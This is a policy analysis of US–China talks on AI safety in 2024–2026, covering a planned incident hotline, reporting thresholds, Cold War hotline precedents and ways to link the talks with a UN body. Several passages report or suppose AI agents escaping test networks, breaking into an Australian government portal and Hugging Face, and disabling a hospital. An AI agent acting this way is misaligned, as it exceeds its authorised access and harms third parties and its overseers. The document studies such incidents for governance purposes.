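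Biden and Xi made more progress in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and said that militaries should develop AI prudently and responsibly. Neither government conceded much on nuclear weapons, since neither was known to be planning to let software launch them, and the commitment included no definitions or means of verification. But the two governments had now agreed on a statement about AI and war, which they had failed to do in Geneva.

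### Unofficial talks

By then, experts and former officials had been meeting for years in unofficial talks, which diplomats call "track 2". The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing began a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019. The participants' work included a shared glossary, because American and Chinese specialists often meant different things by the same term.

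The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that scientists and policy experts from American AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had met Chinese experts in Geneva twice in 2023 without announcing it. In March 2024 a separate series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brought Western and Chinese scientists together in Beijing. Participants including Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or carrying out serious cyberattacks on its own.

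Such people can agree more easily than diplomats because they have no authority over an army or a company and don't have to carry out what they sign. Their work is most useful when officials need something ready to adopt, such as a definition of an incident, which the two governments now need.

### The agreement of September 2026

At their summit in Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials supported such talks because Washington could learn about China's advances, risks and weak points. Beijing could learn the same things about the United States.

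Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on 20 September, during talks that were mainly about trade. Bessent said that evening that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Boston 25 News' *Bessent* (2026). The next day he told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on an "incident line" and would next discuss protocols and which dangers mattered most. Bessent mentioned uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*.

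China's commerce ministry called the New York meeting the first US–China dialogue on AI and said it took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry evidently did not count the earlier talks in Geneva, which diplomats and security officials ran. A finance minister and a vice premier responsible for the economy run the current talks.

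Trump and Xi confirmed the plan at the White House, and both governments published the results as Xi's visit ended on 25 September. Their accounts are nearly the same, as Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) report them:

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
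| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI-related incidents |
| What to call the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Respects the American wording but uses "AI" |

The governments differ openly only on the name. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new term. The Chinese foreign ministry neither accepted nor rejected that account. According to Mint, it replied that it attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording, and that everyone could discuss the question further and seek consensus.

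Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, while Trump uses it for AI in general. A government that wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident could use this difference to argue that the agent involved was not superintelligent and that no "SI incident" had happened. A written definition of the incidents covered would remove this excuse, whatever the talks are called.

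Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the planned incident channel or what each side would tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would be at each end of the line, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

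### What happened in November

Bessent gave the fullest official account of the plan on 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. He added that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

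Six days after he stated this intention, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported, citing Reuters, that the channel was not yet operational and that senior officials were mostly contacting one another directly.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during an Asia-Pacific summit. Bessent and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, sat beside Trump. The Chinese summary promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump said that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards. When a reporter asked what those would be, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

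The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This covers far more than the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, but it is much less certain. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appeared in no written statement from the talks. The Chinese version is vaguer and does not mention armies. Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

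Even Bessent's version would permit a lot, because an officer who approves a target after 20 seconds is "involved" and nobody has said which operations count as "major". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. He also thought there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war.

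Separately, American, Chinese and Russian officials discussed AI in nuclear command systems and a joint declaration against nuclear war before the summit, according to a South China Morning Post report that the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo relayed. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). The officials have not announced any agreement on AI in nuclear command systems.

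The Shenzhen summit does not seem to have counted as the November round of the dialogue. Five days after it, Gilad Abiri (2026) was still discussing what the next talks should cover in the Chinese business publication Caixin, and suggested the duties of developers before they release a system. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported beforehand that the two sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November and were preparing it under the trade mechanism. There is no other known source for that date, and no known account of who attended or what they agreed. The round may have taken place quietly or been delayed until December, when Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami.

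### How an incident channel would work

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave VOA the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Suppose that a Chinese company is testing an agent, which gets out of the test network and does this to a hospital in Ohio. A working channel would need seven steps:

| Step | In the hospital case | What is missing in December 2026 |
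|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection | The company's engineers see from their logs that the agent has left the test network | A common standard for watching agents |
| 2. Report | The company tells the Chinese government | A law in each country that clearly covers such accidents |
| 3. Threshold | Officials decide whether the accident is serious enough to tell Washington | An agreed definition of an incident |
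| 4. Office | The case goes to staff who are on duty day and night | A named office in either country |
| 5. Message | Beijing reports when the attack began, which internet addresses the agent is using and whether it is still running | An agreed form and a secure line |
| 6. Reply | Washington confirms receipt, warns the hospital and asks questions | A deadline for answering |
| 7. Escalation | Ministers, then leaders, speak if the attack continues or looks deliberate | Rules on when to involve them |

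The process could also start with the hospital, which would probably notice that its computers had stopped before the company noticed that its agent was missing. American officials would then use the channel to ask Beijing what it knew. Such inquiries may be more common than voluntary admissions, and both governments would need a rule requiring them to investigate and answer.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The US president can agree to a hotline without new legislation, but officials will have little use for it if they don't know when an incident has happened.

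The United States has no general federal duty of this kind. Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to tell the state's emergency office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law mainly covers injuries, catastrophic risks and models that deceive their developers, so it might not cover an agent that only opened someone's files. The office that receives these reports also has no role in talks with China.

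Chinese rules require faster reporting. Since November 2025, many network operators have had to report a serious cybersecurity incident within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one. But the rules mainly address damage to an operator's own network, and do not clearly cover a company whose AI agent has broken into someone else's, particularly in another country.

Triolo thought one likely trigger for the channel would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, which is a much higher threshold. An agent that opened a folder without authorisation and did nothing else would meet only Triolo's threshold.

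A low reporting threshold gives the other side earlier warning, but it could produce so many notices that staff stop reading them carefully. A high threshold produces few notices, so nobody has practised using the channel when an emergency comes. The governments could use both thresholds. Technical staff would exchange routine notices of unauthorised access weekly, and a hospital or power grid in trouble would trigger an urgent call.

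Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, instead divided incidents by cause, separating accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The distinction helps officials decide how to respond to an incident, but they often can't tell the cause in the first hours, so it would be a poor test of whether to send a notice.

For the office, Triolo suggested dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests companies' models and would be an obvious candidate. China's closest equivalent is a network of research institutes, which could advise an office but would struggle to act as one.

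The staff would have to work at night because Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington. A message sent from Washington at 3 p.m. reaches Beijing at 3 or 4 a.m. The present arrangement depends on Bessent and He Lifeng, who have many other duties and will eventually leave their posts.

Sisson thought both leaders should hear quickly about any incident that affected nuclear command and control or similarly critical systems. That is sensible, though the leaders would be talking before anyone had good evidence. An official who knows the technical details would need to join the call, because otherwise the two presidents might only exchange suspicions.

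### The Australian portal

In one actual case, the slowest steps were those before the affected government found out. The OpenAI agent that got into the Australian government's portal for health statistics opened files there on 18 June 2026. Canberra learned of this 84 days later, on 10 September.

The 84-day delay arose in the first two steps, while the company was finding out what its agent had done and deciding whom to tell. It was not caused by the lack of a line between the two governments. Australia and the United States are close allies that share intelligence every day, and American officials could have called Canberra within the hour if they had known about the agent in June.

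It is harder to say how much of the delay each step caused. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, 32 days after the access to the Australian portal. That gave it a strong reason to search its records for other break-ins, but the Australian government did not know until 10 September, another 52 days later. Searching the records of thousands of agents takes time, so the company may have found the Australian files only shortly before then. In that case better monitoring would have helped most, whereas a duty to report would have helped most if the company found the files in July.

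Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had found the files on 20 July:

- Under a 15-day limit like California's, it would have had to report them by 4 August, 47 days after the access.
- Under a three-day limit, it would have had to report them by 23 July, 35 days after the access.
- If the US government then took one day to pass the report on, Canberra would have known on day 48 or day 36 instead of day 84.

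A channel between governments could have shortened only that last day. The rest of the time saved comes from the limit on the company, and neither limit shortens the first 32 days.

The planned channel would not have carried this notice, because it links only Washington and Beijing. It would have been more useful if the files had been on a Chinese government portal. American officials would have had no trusted colleague to call, and might have spent days deciding whether to admit the breach, whom to tell and what to say. With an agreed form and a duty officer in Beijing, they could have sent the notice that afternoon.

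Triolo's and Chan's thresholds also give different results in this case. The agent got into a government website without permission, which meets Triolo's threshold. It would probably not meet Chan's, because it caused no known serious physical or economic harm. Under Chan's threshold, Beijing might never have heard about an American agent in its health records, and would have been much angrier if it had found out for itself.

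### Earlier hotlines

#### Moscow and Washington

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum to set up a direct line, which opened on 30 August. It was a teletype link, not a telephone, so nobody had to interpret a leader's tone of voice. Each side wrote in its own language, and operators tested the line every hour.

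The line was useful in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, and American carriers sent aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate. An AI notice would likewise explain an alarming act before the other side guessed at the reason.

The hotline agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union did not specify when either government had to use the line. In a second agreement, in September 1971, each side promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. In 1988, 25 years after the hotline agreement, the two countries opened Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers with staff on duty around the clock. The United States and China have so far agreed only on a line, without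 a duty to report incidents or a permanent office.

#### Rules for ships

American and Soviet warships often harassed each other in the 1960s, and some collided. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It required captains to keep their distance, to use agreed signals and not to simulate attacks by pointing guns or missiles at the other side's ships. Naval attachés passed on complaints, and officers from both navies met every year to review the incidents.

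American officers credited the agreement with a marked fall in dangerous encounters. It worked partly because both navies faced the same risk and could see for themselves whether the other was keeping the rules. Naval professionals also conducted the reviews, with little publicity. The US and China could easily copy this with an annual meeting where their engineers review the year's AI incidents. The rules would be harder to copy, because nobody can watch a foreign laboratory's AI agents the way a captain can see where another ship's guns are pointing.

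#### Calls that China did not answer

The record between Washington and Beijing is worse. On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. The US ambassador tried for hours to reach senior Chinese officials, who did not take his calls.

The two countries agreed on a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008, but it did not ensure that they stayed in contact when tensions rose. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in the Biden White House, complained that the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room. In August 2022 China cancelled several military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister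 declined a call from his American counterpart, and his ministry said the United States had not created the proper atmosphere.

There are several explanations. Chinese officers may need approval from political leaders before they can say anything, and in a crisis the leaders may not yet have decided. Beijing also tends to treat military contact as a sign of good relations, so it withdraws contact when relations are bad. Some Chinese strategists also fear that a reliable hotline would make American forces bolder near China's coast by lowering the risk of an accident escalating.

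The last fear applies less to AI. A channel for AI incidents would not make it safer for American aircraft to fly near Hainan, and China could need it for its own companies' accidents as much as for American ones. The other two explanations still apply. If a duty officer in Beijing needed permission to confirm that a message had arrived, that would be almost as bad as having nobody on duty. The governments could reduce the problem by authorising staff in advance to acknowledge every notice and answer a short list of technical questions. They could also test the line every week, so that the caller could learn something from an unanswered call.

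#### A cyber line

An incident channel can deliver an accusation quickly, but it cannot make the accused government admit to it. In the closest precedent, the United States and Russia agreed in 2013 to use the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers for notices about cyber incidents. In October 2016 the Obama administration sent a warning over that link about Russian interference in the American presidential election. Moscow answered but denied the interference, and the two governments came no closer to agreement.

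### Objections and replies

#### Secrets

A notice might reveal to the rival what a company's newest model can do, how investigators caught it, or which flaw it used to get in. If the flaw hasn't been fixed, the rival's hackers could use it too. Triolo said the channel's durability would depend on how it protects sensitive information.

The first notice can be brief. The hospital in Ohio needs to know which addresses to block and whether the agent is still active, but not the model's name or the details of its training. Some officials would still worry about later questions, because the more evidence a government provides that an incident was an accident, the more it reveals about the system that caused it. The government could, for example, share the agent's instructions and a record of its actions but withhold the model itself.

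#### Disbelief

An attacker could send a false notice claiming that a deliberate attack was an accident. An example with invented numbers shows when a notice would still be useful.

Suppose the victim's government thinks at first that an attack is as likely to be deliberate as accidental. It expects a government whose company has caused an accident to send a notice within a day in 80 per cent of cases. It expects a deliberate attacker to send a false notice in 20 per cent. If a notice arrives, the chance that the attack was deliberate falls from 50 to 20 per cent:

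0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2

If no notice arrives, the chance rises to 80 per cent. So a channel that both sides use regularly makes silence informative as well.

The result depends on how fast companies detect accidents. OpenAI took a week in the Hugging Face case. If companies are usually that slow, an honest notice might arrive within a day in only 10 per cent of accidents. A prompt notice would then raise the chance of a deliberate attack to 67 per cent, because attackers would send most of the prompt notices, and silence would be almost no evidence either way. This is another reason to improve detection before relying on the channel.

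A government can also make its notice more believable by including something the other side can check. For example, if Beijing sends a method for shutting down the agent and the method works, American officials have better evidence than a diplomat's assurance.

#### Propaganda

Either government could publish the other's notice to embarrass it. Beijing might use an American admission to argue that American companies are reckless. Bessent has spoken of "dangerous" Chinese models that people use in cyberattacks, and a Chinese notice would give him an example.

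The two sides could agree to keep notices confidential, but the victim of an attack may have to tell its citizens, as Australia did. Beijing would also have more to lose than Washington from a leak. OpenAI and Anthropic have already published accounts of their own agents' break-ins, so a leaked notice about one of them might add little, while Chinese companies disclose much less. Beijing may therefore be slower to send notices, even if it is sincere about the channel. Both governments have a good reason to keep notices private, since a side that publishes one is unlikely to receive another.

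#### Chips

The dialogue has the same leaders and mechanism as the trade talks, so either side could use it as leverage. Critics in Washington fear that the administration might relax its controls on advanced chips to keep the dialogue going. Beijing could also suspend the dialogue in response to a new restriction. In July 2024, it halted nuclear arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

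Neither had happened by late November. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but Xi still met Trump and promised more cooperation on AI. Bessent said afterwards that the restrictions would stay, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. It is mildly encouraging that the meeting went ahead despite the restrictions, though the trade truce gave both sides a reason to stay friendly. The truce runs out on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

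The governments could protect the channel by separating it from the dialogue. Ministers could then cancel an AI policy meeting to protest a chip rule while the duty officers kept answering messages. Soviet and American operators kept testing their line through much worse quarrels. But as long as the only working link is between Bessent and He Lifeng, a breakdown in the trade talks could also stop the warnings.

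Even people who support the channel expect little from the talks around it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. He argued that cooperation is difficult because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. Chan considered an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He also thought Trump was more willing to allow talks because he was confident in the American lead, so a Chinese breakthrough could make him less willing. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University wanted each side to begin by explaining how it sees the risks and what it can do about them domestically. For the channel, the most useful domestic step would be to require companies to report incidents.

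## Ways to connect a US–China forum with a UN body

According to both governments' summaries, the US–China agreement of September 2026 gives the UN no part in the dialogue or the incident channel. If that doesn't change, other countries will learn about AI accidents between the two from leaks and press conferences. The talks could connect with the proposed body in at least four ways, which differ mainly in who acts first.

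| Arrangement | Who moves first | Who gains most | Where it could break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-power deal, then the UN | American and Chinese officials | The two powers | They never agree, or others reject their terms |
| Technical ground from a UN panel | Scientists | Negotiators on both sides | Washington refuses to use UN work |
| Meetings of the five permanent members | Diplomats of the five | The five | Mistrust inside the group, and silence towards everyone else |
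| Other states build the body and leave seats open | Middle powers | Countries with few experts | Companies withhold evidence and the seats stay empty |

### A two-power deal that goes to the UN afterwards

American and Chinese officials could write a short text that defines a serious AI incident and requires each side to report one. After using it for a year, they could offer it to the General Assembly as a model for other states. The UN would then start from a tested text, as supporters of this route tend to believe happened with two Cold War treaties.

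In the late 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union had by far the largest stocks of chemical weapons. In September 1989 they agreed to exchange data on those stocks and visit each other's sites. On 1 June 1990, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed an agreement to stop production, admit each other's inspectors and cut their stocks to 5,000 tons each by the end of 2002. Diplomats from about 40 countries had meanwhile spent years in Geneva negotiating a worldwide ban. They finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 1992, and 130 countries signed it the following January.

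But the quick agreement never took effect, because the two governments did not finish the detailed rules for carrying it out. Russia finished destroying its declared stocks in 2017 and the United States in 2023, both under the slower worldwide convention. The bilateral work still gave the two governments practice for inspections, and it showed other countries that the two biggest owners were serious about disarming.

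Other countries also changed the terms. The United States had wanted to keep 2 per cent of its chemical weapons until every country able to make them had joined the treaty. Many governments objected that this would give countries with chemical weapons a privileged status, and Bush dropped the demand in May 1991. In March 1992 Australia circulated a complete compromise text, which helped end the remaining disputes.

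The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is a purer case of two rivals writing a text for all countries. The United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired the disarmament committee in Geneva. In 1965 they put forward competing drafts, the American one in the committee and the Soviet one at the General Assembly. In August 1967 they presented identical drafts in Geneva, with the article on inspections left blank. Mexico and other countries without nuclear weapons wanted more in return for forgoing them. By January 1968 the two powers had filled in the inspections article and added another obliging states to negotiate on disarmament. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty that June by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions.

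So rivals can draft an agreement together, and other countries can improve it if they see the draft early enough. But Washington and Moscow shared an interest in stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and their treaty let five countries keep them. An AI deal could have the same flaw. The United States and China might find it easiest to agree on limiting what others may have, such as through a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models. Such a ban could reduce a real danger while protecting both countries' lead.

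The Trump administration might also refuse to take an AI deal to the UN. Supporters could remind it of Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), in which Trump, Xi and Putin promised on 19 November to reform the UN so that it meets its "fundamental mission of international peace and security". But none of the declaration's four points mentions AI, and Washington and Beijing do not yet have a detailed text to bring to the UN.

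### Technical ground from a UN panel

Negotiators could instead borrow definitions, incident categories and test methods from scientists. Shortly before the September summit, two scholars who had taken part in the unofficial Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue made proposals that show why negotiators need these. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments could not use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Melanie Sisson proposed that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Neither government has endorsed the proposals.

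A panel could turn "meaningful human control" into measurable facts: how long an officer has to decide, what information the officer sees, whether the officer can refuse, and how often officers do refuse in exercises. The governments would still have to decide how many seconds are enough, because that choice is political and would probably split a panel that tried to make it.

The panel could create a scale for AI incidents, modelled on the one governments have used since 1990 to rate nuclear accidents from 1 to 7. Each country rates its own nuclear accidents and can change the rating as it learns more. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident at 4, then at 5, and then at 7 about a month after the earthquake. An AI scale might start with unauthorised access that does no damage and end with interference in nuclear command. Duty officers in Washington and Beijing could then send a provisional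 rating within an hour and correct it later.

Test methods may be the easiest part to share. In Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), researchers at the University of Pennsylvania point out that AI's standards and testing practices are partly public because the technology has commercial origins. Governments can therefore refer to them in an agreement more easily than to a classified programme. The researchers also think critics exaggerate the problem of AI's rapid development, because armies absorb new technology slowly. If they are right, a definition of human control could stay useful for years, unlike measurements of what the newest model can do.

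This arrangement could fail because the two governments need a definition of an incident before their channel can work, and the Scientific Panel's next annual report is not due until May 2027. A thematic brief would be faster. The non-military limit would also prevent the Scientific Panel from addressing nuclear command, so only the proposed body or UNIDIR could define control in that area.

American hostility to UN work on AI is a harder problem. Officials could avoid it by adopting a definition without citing its source, though the scientists would have to accept going uncredited. But the UN body is not the only possible source of definitions. In early November, governments and AI companies meeting in Paris agreed to build a common framework for assessing the risks of advanced models, drawing on an international network of AI institutes, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos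 y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). The network began in 2024 with the United States as a member, but not China. An American negotiator might prefer the network's methods, and a Chinese negotiator the UN's. If the two groups of scientists don't coordinate, the governments could end up with rival definitions again.

### A small group of the five permanent members

The five permanent members of the Security Council are also the five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states. Their diplomats have met as a group on nuclear matters since 2009. They could add AI to the agenda without anyone's permission. American and Chinese officials could then use the meetings to discuss dangers that neither country can handle alone, such as a false warning of a Russian launch.

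The five have said very little together about AI and nuclear weapons. Most of what exists comes from smaller groups:

| Date | Who spoke | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | All five | A nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought; no mention of AI |
| July 2022 | United States, Britain, France | They will keep people in control of actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
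| November 2024 | United States, China | People should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| November 2026 | United States, China, Russia | They repeated the 2022 sentence and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks; no mention of AI |

There is no known public statement on human control by all five. Perry World House notes that governments find it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches weapons on its own but have not yet made formal commitments. Jensen and colleagues counted seven nuclear-armed states that had promised human control in varying terms. Both accounts can be correct if those promises are political statements rather than formal commitments.

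The five may have gone further in private talks. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, a weak source, citing the Arms Control Association, reports that they hold closed consultations on AI risk as part of the NPT review process. It also reports that no nuclear-armed state supported General Assembly resolution 80/23 of December 2025, which called for human control over nuclear command systems. If so, the five dislike other countries' wording even when they accept much of the principle behind it.

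The three-power declaration could lead to more practical measures. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that the United States, China and Russia notify each other before missile launches, and that China open a nuclear risk reduction centre like the American and Russian ones. On 11 September 2001, officials used the existing centres to reassure Moscow that American forces' heightened alert was not aimed at Russia. A Chinese centre could also handle AI notices, which would give Beijing the permanent office that its channel with Washington lacks.

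The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that China has long refused three-way talks on cutting nuclear arsenals because its own is much smaller. Beijing might find a rule on human control easier to accept, since it would not limit China's warheads. The European Council on Foreign Relations expects Britain and France to hesitate, but thinks their participation could help bring China in.

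A group of the Security Council's five permanent members could connect to the UN through UNIDIR, which already receives money from all five. UNIDIR staff could write technical papers for the group, and the group could give the Council an unclassified summary. The five would gain most, since they could discuss their warning systems in private.

However, the membership excludes countries involved in some of the worst dangers. India and Pakistan fought for several days in May 2025, and Indian aircraft struck deep inside Pakistan. Neither country is one of the five, nor are Israel and North Korea. Countries without nuclear weapons would have even less influence. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of all weapons, and warned about AI in command and early-warning systems. All nine nuclear-armed states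 boycotted the conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an Associated Press story.

### Other states build the body first

Middle powers, countries with some influence but far less than the United States or China, could set up the body themselves and keep seats open for American and Chinese experts. The signatories of September's Finnish–Norwegian declaration are the closest there is to a founding group. The 22 signatories are the president of the European Commission and the leaders of 20 countries, with both the president and the prime minister signing for Finland. The countries include Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

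In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the leaders ask companies for mandatory testing before release and "sufficient access" for independent evaluators. They also ask governments to share reports of serious incidents, and leave the statement open for others to sign. Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, hopes the United States and China will join later. According to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), he would personally like an agency similar to the IAEA inside the UN, but left the form open to avoid putting off governments suspicious of the UN.

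Neither of the two big powers signed, and nor did Britain or France. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) adds that the call creates no agency and sets no technical thresholds. Governments have since made several related proposals:

- France gathered signatures for the Paris Call, a set of commitments on AI safety. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, while the French group CeSIA complained that the text lacks teeth, as Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported.
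- Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has discussed an international "technology stability board" and called for coalitions of like-minded countries.
- Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and is considering a law that would make companies report serious AI incidents, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026).
- Britain and Norway agreed on 12 November to explore sharing test practices and knowledge of advanced AI's risks, in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*.

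Without the leading companies' cooperation, a body that grew out of these efforts could still learn from models with published weights, victims' computers and simulated crises. If Britain passes its law, companies would also have to report the incidents it covers. But the body could not test an unreleased American model or see what a company's own monitoring had missed.

Even well-connected evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access to models. *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI* (2026), an opinion column in The National, claimed that in the summer Anthropic withheld its latest model from Britain's institute for the first time. In the same column, the British MP Emily Darlington warned that countries would not get access to anything the American and Chinese giants wanted to keep from them.

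As an alternative to asking for access, AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, describes a plan for mid-sized economies to pool computing power, energy, talent and data and build their own competitive frontier models. Their scientists could then study every record of at least one advanced system. They would learn how such agents fail in general, but not what an OpenAI agent did in Canberra. The plan would also be a very expensive way to supply an advisory body with evidence.

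In a video message to the November conference in Barbados, Macron said that accepting the Paris Call's principles should be a condition for market access, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Companies would find it much harder to refuse evaluators if refusing meant losing European customers, though the US government would probably treat the condition as a trade barrier.

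American pressure could also break up the group. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), an article in Chinese state media, reported that in August Reuters saw a draft State Department letter telling dozens of countries that they would be excluded from the US AI coalition if they also joined China's. China's organisation had by then grown from 29 members to 38, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). Kazakhstan belongs to both camps and also signed the Finnish–Norwegian call. A UN body might escape such a choice because it belongs to neither camp.

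Middle powers also disagree with each other. Emma Ashford of the Stimson Center told GZERO Media in *Stuck in the middle?* that these countries are more likely to succeed when they focus on narrow issues and avoid confronting the great powers directly. Her point favours a team that investigates incidents at a member's request over a large agency with rules for everyone.

If the founders left seats open for the US and China but wrote all the rules first, the two governments could object that they were being asked to accept rules written by others. The founders could let individual American and Chinese scientists sit on the body from the start, and promise to review the rules when either government joined. They should not expect either government to join soon. France and China, for example, joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, 24 years after it opened for signature.

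### Inclusiveness against speed

After the Shenzhen summit, The Asian Age's *Trump, Xi, Putin Agree on ‘Peace Declaration’* reported smaller states' fear that two or three powers will settle matters that affect everyone. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute told The Korea Times that "the big powers dictate, the small powers suffer", though he was talking about the leaders' attack on international courts. In The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), Gideon Rachman argued that American and Chinese dominance of AI would deepen smaller nations' dependence. He called the summit "simultaneously inconsequential and chilling" and wrote that the leaders had agreed on nothing of significance. In Barbados, Guterres called it "extremely dangerous" that two countries and a few companies hold most of the capacity to turn AI into a weapon.

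Global Times' *What can China-US cooperation contribute to the exploration of AI governance* gave a Chinese reply, arguing that talks between the two powers reduce miscalculation and make conditions more stable for everyone else, while regional groups can write rules that suit their own members. Beijing has an interest in saying so, but the claim about talks is right. Smaller countries gain from a working hotline between Washington and Beijing even if they can't use it themselves. Their objection is much stronger when the two powers decide who may build or use a technology.

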